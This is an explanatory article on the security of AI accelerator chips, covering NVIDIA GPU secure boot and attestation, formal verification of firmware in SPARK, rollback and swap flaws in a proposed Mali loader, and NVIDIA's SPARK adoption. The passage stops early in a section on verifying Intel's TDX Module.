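# Formal verification and vendor trust in AI chip security: what can be proved about firmware and keys

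## How an AI chip shows what it is running, and what a proof means

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated specification for every input the model allows. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and processors, and some now use it on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). These chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), depend on firmware, which is software stored with the chip. Firmware starts the chip, configures it and enforces its lowest-level security rules. The vendor writes and signs the firmware, and certifies the keys the chip uses to identify itself. An outsider who wants to know what a chip is running must therefore trust the vendor in several ways, and proofs can remove the need for some of that trust.

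The commercial setting is confidential computing, which is meant to let customers rent a machine without exposing their code and data to its operator. The hardware isolates the code and data in a trusted execution environment (TEE). NVIDIA added this to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The GPU works with an Intel or AMD processor that shields the memory of the customer's virtual machine. Before sending anything secret, the customer asks for an attestation, which is a statement of what the device has loaded, signed with a key held in the device.

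The scheme relies on three cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same value. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a file and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device.

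### From power-on to running firmware

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of how its GPUs start. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the sequence from patents, talks and the traffic they intercepted between NVIDIA's software and an H100. The GPU-side firmware is closed, so parts of their account are inference.

The first code to run sits in a boot ROM, memory that can't be changed after manufacture. On the H100, the boot ROM belongs to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the GPU itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust, the small part that everything else relies on to behave correctly. The FSP starts when power arrives, without waiting for the host computer. Some boards add a separate security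 chip that starts even earlier. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum about the H100's root of trust, this external chip controls the board's flash memory and authenticates the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's boot ROM then authenticates again.

The host supplies the next images. NVIDIA's driver copies two pieces of firmware from its installation files into ordinary system memory, which the machine's operator can read and write. One is a short loader, the FMC ("first mutable code" in Gu and colleagues' account). The other is the resource manager, which runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP) and controls the rest of the GPU. The driver then sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and starts it. The loader then copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory,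 authenticates it and starts it.

This is secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the check is useful only if the FSP can also verify that the key is NVIDIA's. Chip designers usually do this by permanently storing a hash of the permitted key in ROM or fuses.

The boot order differs between generations. On Ampere, Hopper's predecessor, the chain began in the boot ROM of another processor, SEC2, which started a program called the Booter. The Booter then loaded the resource manager. The driver had to extract code from the GPU's video BIOS and manage the stages itself. Hopper replaced this process with the single message to the FSP. According to the forum answer, SEC2 now comes last on the H100, after the external chip, the FSP and the GSP, but Gu and colleagues could not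 observe the handover from GSP to SEC2 because it happens inside the silicon.

Blackwell's boot process seems less uniform. Hubbard's (2026) Linux driver patch, *select FSP Chain of Trust version*, uses version 1 of the message exchange for Hopper and version 2 for Blackwell. Gu and colleagues also found signs in NVIDIA's driver that, from Blackwell on, the GSP can start through SEC2 instead. At least one product seems to do this. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a desktop machine with a Blackwell chip posted an error log in which the driver timed out waiting for SEC2's secure boot. A proof about NVIDIA's boot chain therefore has to specify which chip it covers.

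### How measurements accumulate

Secure boot happens inside the chip, where a remote party cannot see it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that a valid signature does not show that firmware is free of vulnerabilities, or that the vendor has not since revoked it. The chip therefore also records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or settings that let others tell what it loaded.

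The order of work matters here. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the document that supplies the field's standard vocabulary, describe a cascade in which each stage measures the next before starting it. A stage must have no means of altering the record about itself, or malicious code could simply overwrite its own measurement. The usual remedy is a register that software can extend but never set. To extend it, the hardware joins the old value to the new measurement and hashes the pair:

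new = H(old || measurement)

According to the forum answer, the H100 keeps its measurements in extendable registers. A toy hash that can be worked by hand shows what the formula does. The hash treats the input as one number, multiplies it by 31, adds 7, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The first firmware image is the bytes 12 34 56, the second is 78 90 12, and the register starts at 00. In the altered case, only the last byte of the first image changes, from 56 to 55.

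| Step | Genuine firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of first image | H(123456) = 08 | H(123455) = 74 |
| Register after first stage | H(00 08) = 61 | H(00 74) = 70 |
| Measurement of second image | H(789012) = 53 | H(789012) = 53 |
| Register after second stage | H(61 53) = 48 | H(70 53) = 12 |

The second image is the same in both columns, but the final value differs because it also depends on what was loaded earlier. Loading the two genuine images in reverse order also changes the final value, to 57.

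The security of attestation depends on the hash function, and the one in the toy example is easy to defeat. An attacker could replace the first image with 12 35 53, which is 97 more than the original and has the same measurement. Or the attacker could leave the register at 70 and look for a second image whose measurement is 26, which brings the final value back to 48. Nobody knows a feasible way to do either with SHA-384. Every proof about attestation assumes that no such way exists, a mathematical belief supported by decades of failed attacks.

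### The report and the comparison

A list of hashes is useless to someone who cannot tell which chip it came from. Each NVIDIA GPU therefore holds a secret identity key in its fuses (a later section covers how keys get into chips and who could copy them at that point). According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

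The program that checks a report (the verifier) starts with five certificates. The GPU supplies the two lowest in the chain, for the attestation key and the device's identity. The driver supplies the other three, for the NVIDIA authority that provisioned the chip, the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks the signatures up to the root and queries an NVIDIA server to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

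Next the verifier fetches the report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block of data identifying the versions of the driver and the video BIOS. The verifier uses those version numbers to download signed files of reference values from NVIDIA. These are the measurements that NVIDIA says genuine, current firmware should produce. The verifier compares each record with its reference value, and if even one doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to ready and begin work. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for a single Blackwell GPU as for a Hopper one.

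The relying party is whoever acts on the outcome of verification. Birkholz and colleagues separate that role from the verifier, the "endorser" who vouches for the device, and the provider of reference values, but they allow one organisation to hold several roles. NVIDIA holds most of them, since it signs the firmware, certifies the keys, publishes the reference values, runs the revocation server and offers a remote verification service. Customers can use another verifier. Intel (2026), for example, runs a service that checks its own processors and NVIDIA's GPUs in a single workflow, though the GPU's identity still depends on NVIDIA's certificates.

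A hash match shows that the chip loaded the same bits the vendor approved, but not that those bits do what the vendor believes they do. This problem is most serious at the bottom of the stack, where Birkholz and colleagues use "root of trust" for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that "immutability and formal verification provide the foundation" for such a root. Of the two, formal verification needs more explanation.

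### What a proof consists of

A proof about a computer system has three inputs. The model (M) is a mathematical description of the system, such as the meaning of its source code or of its circuit design. The specification (S) states exactly what behaviour someone requires. The assumptions (A) cover everything the model takes for granted about the world around it. The theorem then has the form

for every x, if A(x) then S(x, M(x))

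where x ranges over all inputs and starting states. "Every" is the attraction. A tester who tries a billion firmware images has left nearly all possible images untried, whereas a proof covers them together. People, or increasingly AI systems, find the argument, and a program checks each step. That checker becomes one more thing to rely on, though it can be small.

A natural specification for the FSP, which decides whether to start the loader, would be that the loader runs only if its signature is valid under NVIDIA's key. An engineer might prove this correctly and still leave the chip open to attack, since an old version of the loader, with a security flaw that NVIDIA has since fixed, also carries a valid signature. The operator could install the old version and exploit the flaw. Nertney and Mandakolathur list such rollback attacks among the threats NVIDIA means to stop, so the specification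 also needs a clause about version numbers.

False assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose the model treats the loader as a fixed string of bytes, although the real loader starts in system memory that a hostile operator controls. If the FSP checked the signature there and then fetched the code, the operator could swap the code between the two steps. The theorem would still be true, but only for a system whose memory doesn't change. Gu and colleagues report that the FSP copies the code first and checks its private copy, which prevents the swap. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, so no input satisfies them and the theorem holds for any program.

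It helps when designers write down their assumptions. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for running work on strangers' machines without trusting the machines' owners, their operating systems or the network. It contains no formal proof, but it lists the assumptions a proof would need, including that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware correctly enforces isolation, that NVIDIA's attestation reports the true state of the device, and that the cryptography is secure. Side-channel leakage beyond what the vendors document is out of scope. A proof based on these assumptions could be valuable to the system's users, but it could not show that NVIDIA's attestation works, because that is one of the assumptions.

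The model is the hardest of the three for an outsider to obtain. Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor signs the H100's reports. The patents point to SEC2, an NVIDIA talk points to the FSP, and the forum answer names a partition of the GSP. They argue that it makes no difference to security, since the FSP and SEC2 both lie inside the trusted boundary, and that seems right for a customer's purposes. It matters for a proof, though, because the model has to describe the signing processor's code. They also scanned the H100's control registers from the position of a hostile operator. With confidential mode on, 1,042 of roughly 4.2 million fields still returned data, while the rest returned zeros or errors. Proving that none of those 1,042 fields reveals anything about a customer's work would require knowing what they do, which NVIDIA has not published.

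### Four claims that "verified" can cover

A company that calls firmware formally verified may be making any of four claims, which vary widely in strength. The signature check is again a useful example.

The weakest claim is that the code has no run-time errors, meaning that it never reads past the end of a buffer, overflows a number or divides by zero. Proving this is useful because attackers often exploit these faults, and much industrial work starts at this level, including firmware that NVIDIA writes in the SPARK programming language. But code with no run-time errors can still be insecure, as a signature checker would be if it accepted every signature.

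A proof of functional correctness rules that out by showing that the code returns the right answer, as defined by the specification, for every input. A signature check must return "accept" when the signature satisfies the RSA equations for the given image and key, and "reject" otherwise. The specification must define the right answer completely, which takes a page or two of standard mathematics for a signature but could take a book for a resource manager.

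Code can return all the right answers and still give away a key by how long it takes over them. Secrecy, or non-leakage, needs its own definition, which compares pairs of runs. For any public input p and any two secrets k and k′, an observer must see the same thing:

Obs(M(p, k)) = Obs(M(p, k′))

What a proof guarantees depends on what Obs includes. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 encrypted memory transfers between the processor and the GSP. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took markedly longer, so an operator who timed a transfer might infer its size. A proof in which Obs included only message contents would not rule out this leak. If Obs also included time, the proof would fail until someone either removed the timing difference or declared that sizes are not secret.

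Protocol authentication concerns an exchange of messages and an attacker who can read, block, replay and forge them. For attestation, the claim is roughly that whenever a verifier accepts a report as device d's answer to a fresh random challenge, device d produced that report for that challenge. Researchers have analyzed SPDM, the industry protocol that NVIDIA's driver and GPU use to set up their session keys, in this way. They usually assume that the cryptography is unbreakable and that each party follows the protocol exactly. The result therefore applies to the protocol's design and does not rule out flaws in its implementation, such as a buffer overflow in the code that reads the messages.

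None of the four implies all the others, and a chip needs each of them somewhere.

### Certificates of conformity

Buyers see the word "certified" more often than "proved". A certificate of conformity records that an evaluator checked a product against a standard and found that it met the requirements. It is unrelated to the key certificates described above.

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for modules that hold keys and perform cryptography. An accredited laboratory runs the algorithms in a named version of a module on test inputs, reads the module's documentation and source code, and, at the higher of the four levels, examines its resistance to physical tampering. The two governments' programme then issues the certificate. Common Criteria is a broader, international scheme. The vendor normally supplies a document stating the product's security claims, and a laboratory evaluates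 the product against it at one of seven standard assurance levels. Only the levels near the top require formal methods. Even the seventh level requires a formal treatment of the security policy and the design, but not a proof that the source code implements them.

Certification has some advantages over proof. A certification laboratory may see source code that the vendor shows nobody else, and it can attack a physical chip with a laser. But it cannot cover every input, and outsiders cannot repeat its work. Anyone with the code, the specification and the proof can rerun the proof checker, but this is only an advantage if the vendor releases all three. Nertney and Mandakolathur's sentence about formal verification comes without a theorem, a model or a list of assumptions, so readers of their white paper have to take it on trust, like any other assurance from NVIDIA.

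### Who is relying on the answer

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. The same chip with the same attestation can be good enough for one party and nearly useless to another.

A customer protecting data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) worries chiefly about the operator of the machine. This customer already more or less trusts NVIDIA and wants to be sure that its mechanisms work against everyone else. The customer usually keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only after a successful attestation, as NVIDIA recommends for its confidential containers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the customer checks evidence from the processor and the GPU together. If the check fails, the customer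 keeps the key and loses a day. With several GPUs, the evidence does not cover everything that needs checking. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a tenant on a Blackwell B300 server cannot yet tie the software that manages the links between GPUs, or the routing tables it programs, to the attestation.

An export-control authority is in a weaker position. It might want to know whether a licensed chip is still with the licensed buyer, or whether firmware that limits its use is still running. Its adversary is the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and may have years to attack it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, and the H100 protects the memory inside its package with access control rather than encryption. These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud customer, but they cover much of what the authority has to guard against.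 An owner who extracted a chip's key could impersonate that chip from anywhere, and an owner who didn't want to answer could disconnect the chip. However, the authority may have legal power over the vendor, so it has less reason to worry about the vendor's honesty.

A guide to confidential GPU computing from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, explains that a relying party can compare a chip's measurements with the GPU vendor's reference values. This check depends on the vendor's honesty, which is a problem for a state that distrusts the vendor's government. If the US government compelled NVIDIA to add a hidden function to its firmware, NVIDIA would sign the new image and publish its hash as the reference value, and every check in the procedure would succeed. Such a state needs evidence about the contents of the firmware that its own experts can re-examine, and some reason to believe that the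 chip in its data centre matches what they examined.

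## Writing chip firmware so that it can be proved

This kind of evidence is easiest to produce when programmers write the firmware with a proof in mind. Engineers can also verify finished code, as the next section describes, but most firmware is in C, which makes verification hard. The C standard leaves the result of many errors undefined, so a program that writes past the end of a buffer may crash, keep running or let an attacker take control. C pointers can also refer to almost any memory, so a proof has to account for the possibility that any write has changed any variable.

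NVIDIA has rewritten some of its firmware in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada that leaves out features that hinder automatic proof. Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024), writing on behalf of SPARK's development team in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, explain that nothing in the language has undefined behaviour, that functions can't change anything outside themselves, and that two names can't refer to the same memory in the same context. SPARK had no pointers until 2019. It now allows them under a rule, made popular by the language Rust, that each piece of data has only one owner at a time. With these restrictions, programmers can write the specification in the same file as the code, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets it.

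### From contract to formula

A SPARK specification consists mostly of contracts. A procedure's contract has a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which then holds when the procedure returns.

Firmware constantly copies bytes into fixed-size buffers, and programmers often get buffer handling wrong. AdaCore's *Avoiding Vulnerabilities in Crypto Code with SPARK* (2022) describes a buffer overflow in the SHA-3 designers' own C code for the hash function, which Python and PHP also used. As an example, the SPARK procedure below copies the first Len bytes of a 256-byte message into a 64-byte field.

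```ada
type Byte    is mod 256;
type Message is array (0 .. 255) of Byte;
type Field   is array (0 .. 63)  of Byte;

procedure Copy (Src : in Message; Dst : in out Field; Len : in Natural)
with
  Pre  => Len <= 64,
  Post => (for all K in 0 .. 63 =>
             Dst (K) = (if K < Len then Src (K) else Dst'Old (K)))
is
begin
  for J in 0 .. Len - 1 loop
    Dst (J) := Src (J);
    pragma Loop_Invariant
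      (for all K in 0 .. 63 =>
         Dst (K) = (if K <= J then Src (K) else Dst'Loop_Entry (K)));
  end loop;
end Copy;
```

The precondition limits Len to 64. The postcondition requires the first Len bytes of the field to match the message and the rest to keep their old values, which SPARK writes as Dst'Old.

The proof tool, GNATprove, does not run this code. It translates the code and its contracts into logical formulas called verification conditions. If all of them are true, the program has no run-time errors and meets its contracts. One verification condition concerns the assignment inside the loop, which would be an error if J fell outside the field:

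for all Len and J: if 0 ≤ Len ≤ 64 and 0 ≤ J ≤ Len − 1, then 0 ≤ J ≤ 63

The "if" part comes from the precondition and the loop's bounds, and the "then" part from the size of the field. GNATprove passes the formula to an automatic solver, which looks for a counterexample, a set of values that makes the "if" part true and the "then" part false. A counterexample would need J to be at least 64, but J is at most Len − 1, which is at most 63. No counterexample exists, so the formula holds for every input. Without the precondition, Len has no upper limit, and the solver can find a counterexample such as Len = 65 and J = 64, where the last byte is just past the end of the field.

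The postcondition takes more work to prove because the solver cannot follow a loop for an unknown number of passes, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true on every pass. Here, the invariant is that the field matches the message up to position J and is unchanged after it. GNATprove generates one formula to show that the invariant holds on the first pass and another to show that each pass preserves it, which together make a proof by induction. The loop ends with J equal to Len − 1, when the invariant is equivalent to the postcondition. If Len is 0, the loop never runs, and the postcondition only requires the field to stay unchanged.

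The proof of Copy assumes the precondition, so GNATprove has to prove it at each call from SPARK code. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) show this with a procedure that takes a string and an index. For a five-character string, the tool proves the precondition when the index is 2, but when the index is 10 it warns that the precondition might fail and gives 10 as the counterexample. If Len came from a message that an attacker wrote, the proof of the call to Copy would fail until the programmer added a check that Len is at most 64, whereas a C compiler would accept the code without the check.

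A failed proof does not always mean the code is faulty, because solvers also fail on true formulas that are too hard for them. The programmer then adds intermediate steps, often as "ghost code" that exists only for the proof and that the compiler discards. According to Chapman and colleagues, SPARK mostly uses three general-purpose solvers and a more specialised one. More than one solver can prove most formulas, but a small percentage depend on a single solver, and a change to the code or the tool can break those proofs. Anyone who accepts a proof is also trusting GNATprove's translation and the solver that gave the answer, and both GNATprove and the solvers are large programs.

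### How much to prove

Chapman and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Bronze means that the program sets every variable before reading it and that no two names conflict by referring to the same memory. Silver also means that the program has no run-time errors. At Gold, the programmer also proves selected properties important to the application, and Platinum requires a complete functional specification of every procedure and function. In the Copy example, the precondition and the formula about J belong to Silver. A version of Copy that did nothing would also reach Silver, because only the postcondition rules it out.

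Chapman and colleagues treat Silver as the normal minimum, because it excludes a large class of faults for fairly little extra work. It also works for large programs. The British air traffic control system iFACTS has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, and its developers proved over 120,000 verification conditions to show that it has no run-time errors.

Higher levels can cost much more. For a library of red-black trees, a data structure for fast searching, the contracts were twice the size of the code and the ghost code five times. The work can pay for itself in speed, though. SPARKNaCl, a cryptographic library at Gold, has automated proofs of some key correctness properties, so its developers can safely switch off run-time checks and let the compiler optimise aggressively. On a small RISC-V processor it generates a signature more than three times as fast as TweetNaCl, the C library it reimplements.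 (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions.)

None of the four levels covers timing, so even a signature routine at Platinum could leak its key that way.

### Two faults in an error-free loader

A firmware loader at Silver never overruns a buffer, whatever image an attacker gives it. Its programmers might go further and prove that it runs an image b only if the signature is valid:

Runs(b) ⇒ Valid(key, b)

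The previous section described two attacks that this specification does not rule out. In one, the operator installs an old, vulnerable image that the vendor signed. In the other, the operator swaps the image after the loader has checked it. Contracts can exclude both attacks, but only if they contain the right clauses, and a published design for Arm's Mali GPUs shows how easy it is to get the details wrong.

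*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a defence against the MOLE attack. The Mali GPU contains a microcontroller that schedules its work, and the operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware without checking a signature. An attacker who controls the driver can therefore substitute firmware that copies data out of protected memory at more than 40 megabytes per second and changes the results of AI models. FAARM moves the loading into the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the Arm processor. The vendor signs the firmware's hash and a manifest that includes a version number, and the monitor keeps the last accepted version number in protected storage.

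To exclude rollback, the specification needs a minimum version, which here is the last one accepted:

Runs(b) ⇒ Valid(key, b) and version(b) ≥ minimum

The specification must also state that the minimum version number never decreases. The signature must cover the version number, as it does in FAARM, or an attacker could relabel an old image as a newer one. The proof would also assume that the hardware protects the stored minimum from the attacker.

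FAARM's pseudocode uses a stricter test, requiring the new version to be greater than the last accepted one. Suppose the stored number is 6 and the monitor accepts version 7. It then stores 7. At the next start the driver presents version 7 again, and because 7 is not greater than 7, the monitor refuses the firmware it ran the day before. This loader satisfies the rollback clause, as would one that refused every image. The specification needs another clause that runs in the opposite direction:

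Valid(key, b) and version(b) ≥ minimum ⇒ Accepts(b)

With that clause in place, a solver would immediately find the fault, for example when the version and minimum are both 7. Hasan's testing did not reveal it. He reports that his prototype accepted valid firmware in all 50 attempts, but the printed test would allow this only if each attempt used a higher version number or a fresh counter.

Even the corrected clauses only compare version numbers, so the loader has to accept a flawed image if the vendor signs it and gives it a higher version number.

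The swap attack depends on the order of steps. FAARM's pseudocode hashes the firmware, checks the signature and the version, writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and then locks that memory. The monitor reads the firmware twice, once to hash it and once to write it. The signature check establishes Valid(key, b₁) for the bytes b₁ that the monitor hashes, but the microcontroller runs b₂, the bytes that the monitor writes. If the package is still in memory that the driver can write to, an attacker on another processor core could change it between the two reads, and the lock would then protect the attacker's version. Hasan calls the sequence atomic, which would be right if the monitor had first moved the package into memory that the driver can't write to, but the pseudocode has no such step.

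The missing clause requires the bytes that run to be the same bytes that passed the check (b₂ = b₁). A loader can satisfy it by checking and running a private copy, as NVIDIA's FSP does.

A proof tool does not automatically catch this fault. SPARK assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. If something outside the program can also write to that memory, the programmer has to declare this so that the tool treats each read as a new, unknown value. The proof of the printed sequence would then fail, but without the declaration the tool could prove the faulty loader correct.

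Hasan tested FAARM but did not formally verify it. He emulated the secure monitor in software on a cloud service, without a Mali chip, and kept the version counter in an ordinary file. Checking the hash and signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average. This suggests the checks would take little time, but the tests cannot rule out that an attacker could bypass them.

### What NVIDIA has moved to SPARK

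The fullest public account of NVIDIA's use of SPARK is AdaCore's case study *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*. AdaCore sells SPARK tools and support, so the case study is partly an advertisement, but its claims come largely from named NVIDIA staff. NVIDIA also helped to publish it in November 2022, according to AdaCore's *NVIDIA Security Team* (2022). In the case study, Daniel Rohrer, NVIDIA's vice president of software security, explains that the company wanted a measurable way to tell when security work was finished, which testing could not provide. His team suggested that the company stop using C, an idea he calls "fairly heretical".

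In the last quarter of 2018, NVIDIA tried SPARK on two applications. One ran without an operating system and acted as a root of trust for code on several other security processors. The other ran on a real-time operating system and resized protected regions of memory. A small team converted nearly all of the code from C to SPARK in three months. NVIDIA began using SPARK on selected pieces of firmware in 2019. It had five trained developers at the end of the trial and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022.

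By then, NVIDIA's teams were using SPARK for the authentication and integrity checks on the overall GPU firmware image, for boot ROM and secure monitor firmware, and for parts of an isolation kernel in an embedded operating system. Chapman and colleagues add hypervisors and automotive device drivers to the list. The case study gives no processor names or GPU generations, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether, for example, the boot ROM of the H100's FSP is among these components.

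NVIDIA has mostly used SPARK for small pieces of code. James Xu, who manages GPU software security, had expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C, but found the delay only "a minor annoyance" when his engineers kept to small, well-isolated components. Cameron Buschardt, who designs the embedded operating system, describes his first attempts to prove anything complicated as "disastrous". He later found that compiled SPARK modules ran as fast as their C equivalents.

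Because SPARK links with C, NVIDIA did not have to convert everything at once, but the proofs do not fully cover calls between the two languages. In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Marko Mitic of NVIDIA explains that when SPARK code calls C code, the tool proves the precondition, but engineers have to test the postcondition because the C code does not guarantee it. Similarly, if C code called Copy with a Len of 200, the proof would not apply, because nobody had proved the precondition for that call. Buschardt's team saw no need for run-time checks because it had proved all its properties. Without such checks, this call to Copy would write 136 bytes past the end of the field.

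Mitic and Adam Zabrocki, NVIDIA's director of offensive security, gave the most recent account in talks at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in 2025. According to Zabrocki's *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), NVIDIA began replacing its own Falcon control processors with RISC-V ones in 2016. Each chipset now has 10 to 40 of these cores, and total shipments of them passed one billion in 2024. The company designed its own secure boot and attestation for them, as well as a separation kernel, a small program that divides a core's software into isolated partitions. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a blog account of the Black Hat talk, adds that NVIDIA wrote the boot ROM and the separation kernel in SPARK.

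The billion figure is a count of processors, and nobody has published how many of them run SPARK code or how much each one runs. AdaCore's account of the DEF CON talk refers to proofs in "selected modules", and Sundaram's post on NVIDIA's blog, *Maximum Security Vision*, refers to "certain firmware elements".

### Which parts have functional proofs

According to the case study's summary, NVIDIA shows the absence of run-time errors in its most critical components and proves that its root-of-trust applications conform to their specifications. AdaCore does not list those applications or give the specifications.

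The interviewees are more cautious about the boot chain. Xu and Varun Kumar, whose GPU firmware group works on functions such as secure boot and firmware update, both describe the benefit as the absence of run-time errors. For his operating system, Buschardt also needs a proof that the critical portions of the code are functionally identical to his model. Chapman and colleagues put NVIDIA's work as a whole at Gold, which means that NVIDIA has proved selected functional properties, but they do not name those properties either.

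| Firmware | Absence of run-time errors | Functional proof |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and firmware update | Claimed by NVIDIA managers | Possibly covered by AdaCore's general statement about root-of-trust applications |
| Boot ROM | Claimed for the parts in SPARK | Possibly covered by the same statement |
| Secure monitor | Probable, since NVIDIA uses SPARK for it | None reported |
| Isolation kernel (2022 account) | Claimed | Claimed for critical portions, with no properties published |
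| Separation kernel (2025 account) | Claimed in a blog account of the talk | Unclear |

The two kernels in the table may be the same kernel at different stages. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a short third-party summary, calls the 2025 separation kernel "formally verified" but does not state which properties were verified. Zabrocki's own abstract only calls the kernel "purpose-built". Security Point Break describes what the tools prove, giving memory leaks, null pointers and other run-time errors as examples.

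A separation kernel without run-time errors could still give two partitions access to the same memory, because a wrong entry in a permissions table is not a run-time error. Proving isolation requires a theorem, like the one for secrecy in the previous section, that what one partition does never changes what another observes if no permitted channel connects them. NVIDIA may have proved this, but no such claim appears in these accounts.

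The public evidence therefore indicates that at least some of the code that checks NVIDIA's signatures is written in SPARK, and that this part very probably has no buffer overflows or similar faults. It does not show whether NVIDIA has also proved that the code rejects every invalid signature and every outdated image.

### What NVIDIA's red team still found

NVIDIA has a red team that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses before others do. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) describes how the team examined firmware written in SPARK in 2021 and found a flaw in the RISC-V specification rather than in the firmware. In 2022 the team presented a review of 17 high-impact projects it had evaluated since 2020.

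Moy summarises the review in *When Formal Verification with SPARK is the Strongest Link*. The team compared three projects in SPARK with six in C or C++, and Zabrocki called the difference "huge". The SPARK projects had fewer security bugs, and the ones the team found were "deeper", in the software's design or at the interface between software and hardware. Moy explains that the reviewers no longer had to look for simple memory errors, which the team had noted make up about 70 per cent of security bugs in long-running records from Microsoft and from Google's Chrome browser.

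The comparison favours SPARK, but it is small, and Moy, who works on SPARK at AdaCore, gives no bug counts. NVIDIA also says it tends to use SPARK for small, isolated pieces of code, which would probably contain fewer bugs in any language. The kinds of bug are better evidence than the number, since a proof of no run-time errors should remove memory faults but leave design faults, and the team reported this pattern. It is harder to say how much this reduces the total risk in firmware, because the 70 per cent figure comes from much larger programs that run on ordinary computers.

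The red team thought the remaining bugs could do harm. Tereshkin and Zabrocki (2022), in *Exploitation in the era of formal verification*, promised to show real vulnerabilities that are "still possible in the formally proven software" and a working exploit for one of them. The faults in the Mali loader are of the same general kind. Accepting an old image is a design error, and reading an image twice from memory that someone else can write to is an error at the boundary between the program and the machine. A proof can rule out either error once an engineer has thought of it, and red teams are useful partly because they think of errors that the specification's writers missed.

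### Who can rerun the proofs

GNATprove is open source, but outsiders cannot use it to check NVIDIA's results because NVIDIA has not published the proofs or the source code they cover. A useful release would include the firmware source with its contracts, the tool's version and settings, and a list of the warnings that engineers overrode by hand. Chapman and colleagues note that SPARK users can justify a check they believe will never fail in practice, and that someone should review these justifications together with the assumptions about hardware and foreign code. Outsiders would also need a way to rebuild the signed image from the source, because an attestation contains only the image's hash.

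Some customers may see more than the public. Buschardt describes being able to show customers proof that a component meets its specification, and Xu tells external auditors that they don't need to check the code line by line for misused pointers or overflows. Both practices make sense between companies that already trust each other.

A government that suspects a hidden function in the firmware would gain little from Xu's assurance, even if it could rerun the proof, because deliberately hidden code can be as free of overflows as any other code. To rule out a hidden function, the government's experts would need a functional specification strict enough to forbid any behaviour it does not list, and they would have to read that specification themselves.

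## Checking firmware that already exists

NVIDIA has moved only selected pieces of its firmware to SPARK. For code that stays in C, engineers can try automatic tools that analyze the finished source code and look for a proof or a counterexample. The largest public trial of these tools on commercial firmware examined the Intel TDX Module, which runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a virtual machine from the operator of the server, and firmware called the TDX Module enforces that protection. This matters to AI chips because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a virtual machine protected in this way. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds the customer's code and data before they go to the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection too,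 however good the GPU's own firmware is.

Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, so outsiders can analyse it. NVIDIA keeps its GPU-side firmware closed, and there seems to be no comparable public study of any GPU's firmware. Huang (2026), writing for an Intel security team in *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, says the TDX work was, to the team's knowledge, the first large-scale study of automatic verification on commodity firmware of any kind. GPU firmware also controls hardware registers directly, so it would probably cause similar problems for the tools.

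### One run for every input

The module offers 108 functions, 77 to the host software that manages the server and 31 to the protected virtual machines. The host uses its functions for tasks such as creating a virtual machine, setting up its encryption key and adding memory. Since the host may be hostile, each function has to recognise and reject invalid requests.

A symbolic tool calls a function with unknowns instead of the particular values used in an ordinary test. Suppose a function needs the address of a 4,096-byte page, which must be a multiple of 4,096, but the programmer mistakenly checks only for multiples of 2,048. A test with the address 1,000 misses the mistake because the function correctly rejects that address. The symbolic tool uses an unknown address a and follows both outcomes of the check. On the path where the function accepts the address, a must be a multiple of 2,048.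 A solver then looks for such a value that is not a multiple of 4,096 and finds a = 2,048.

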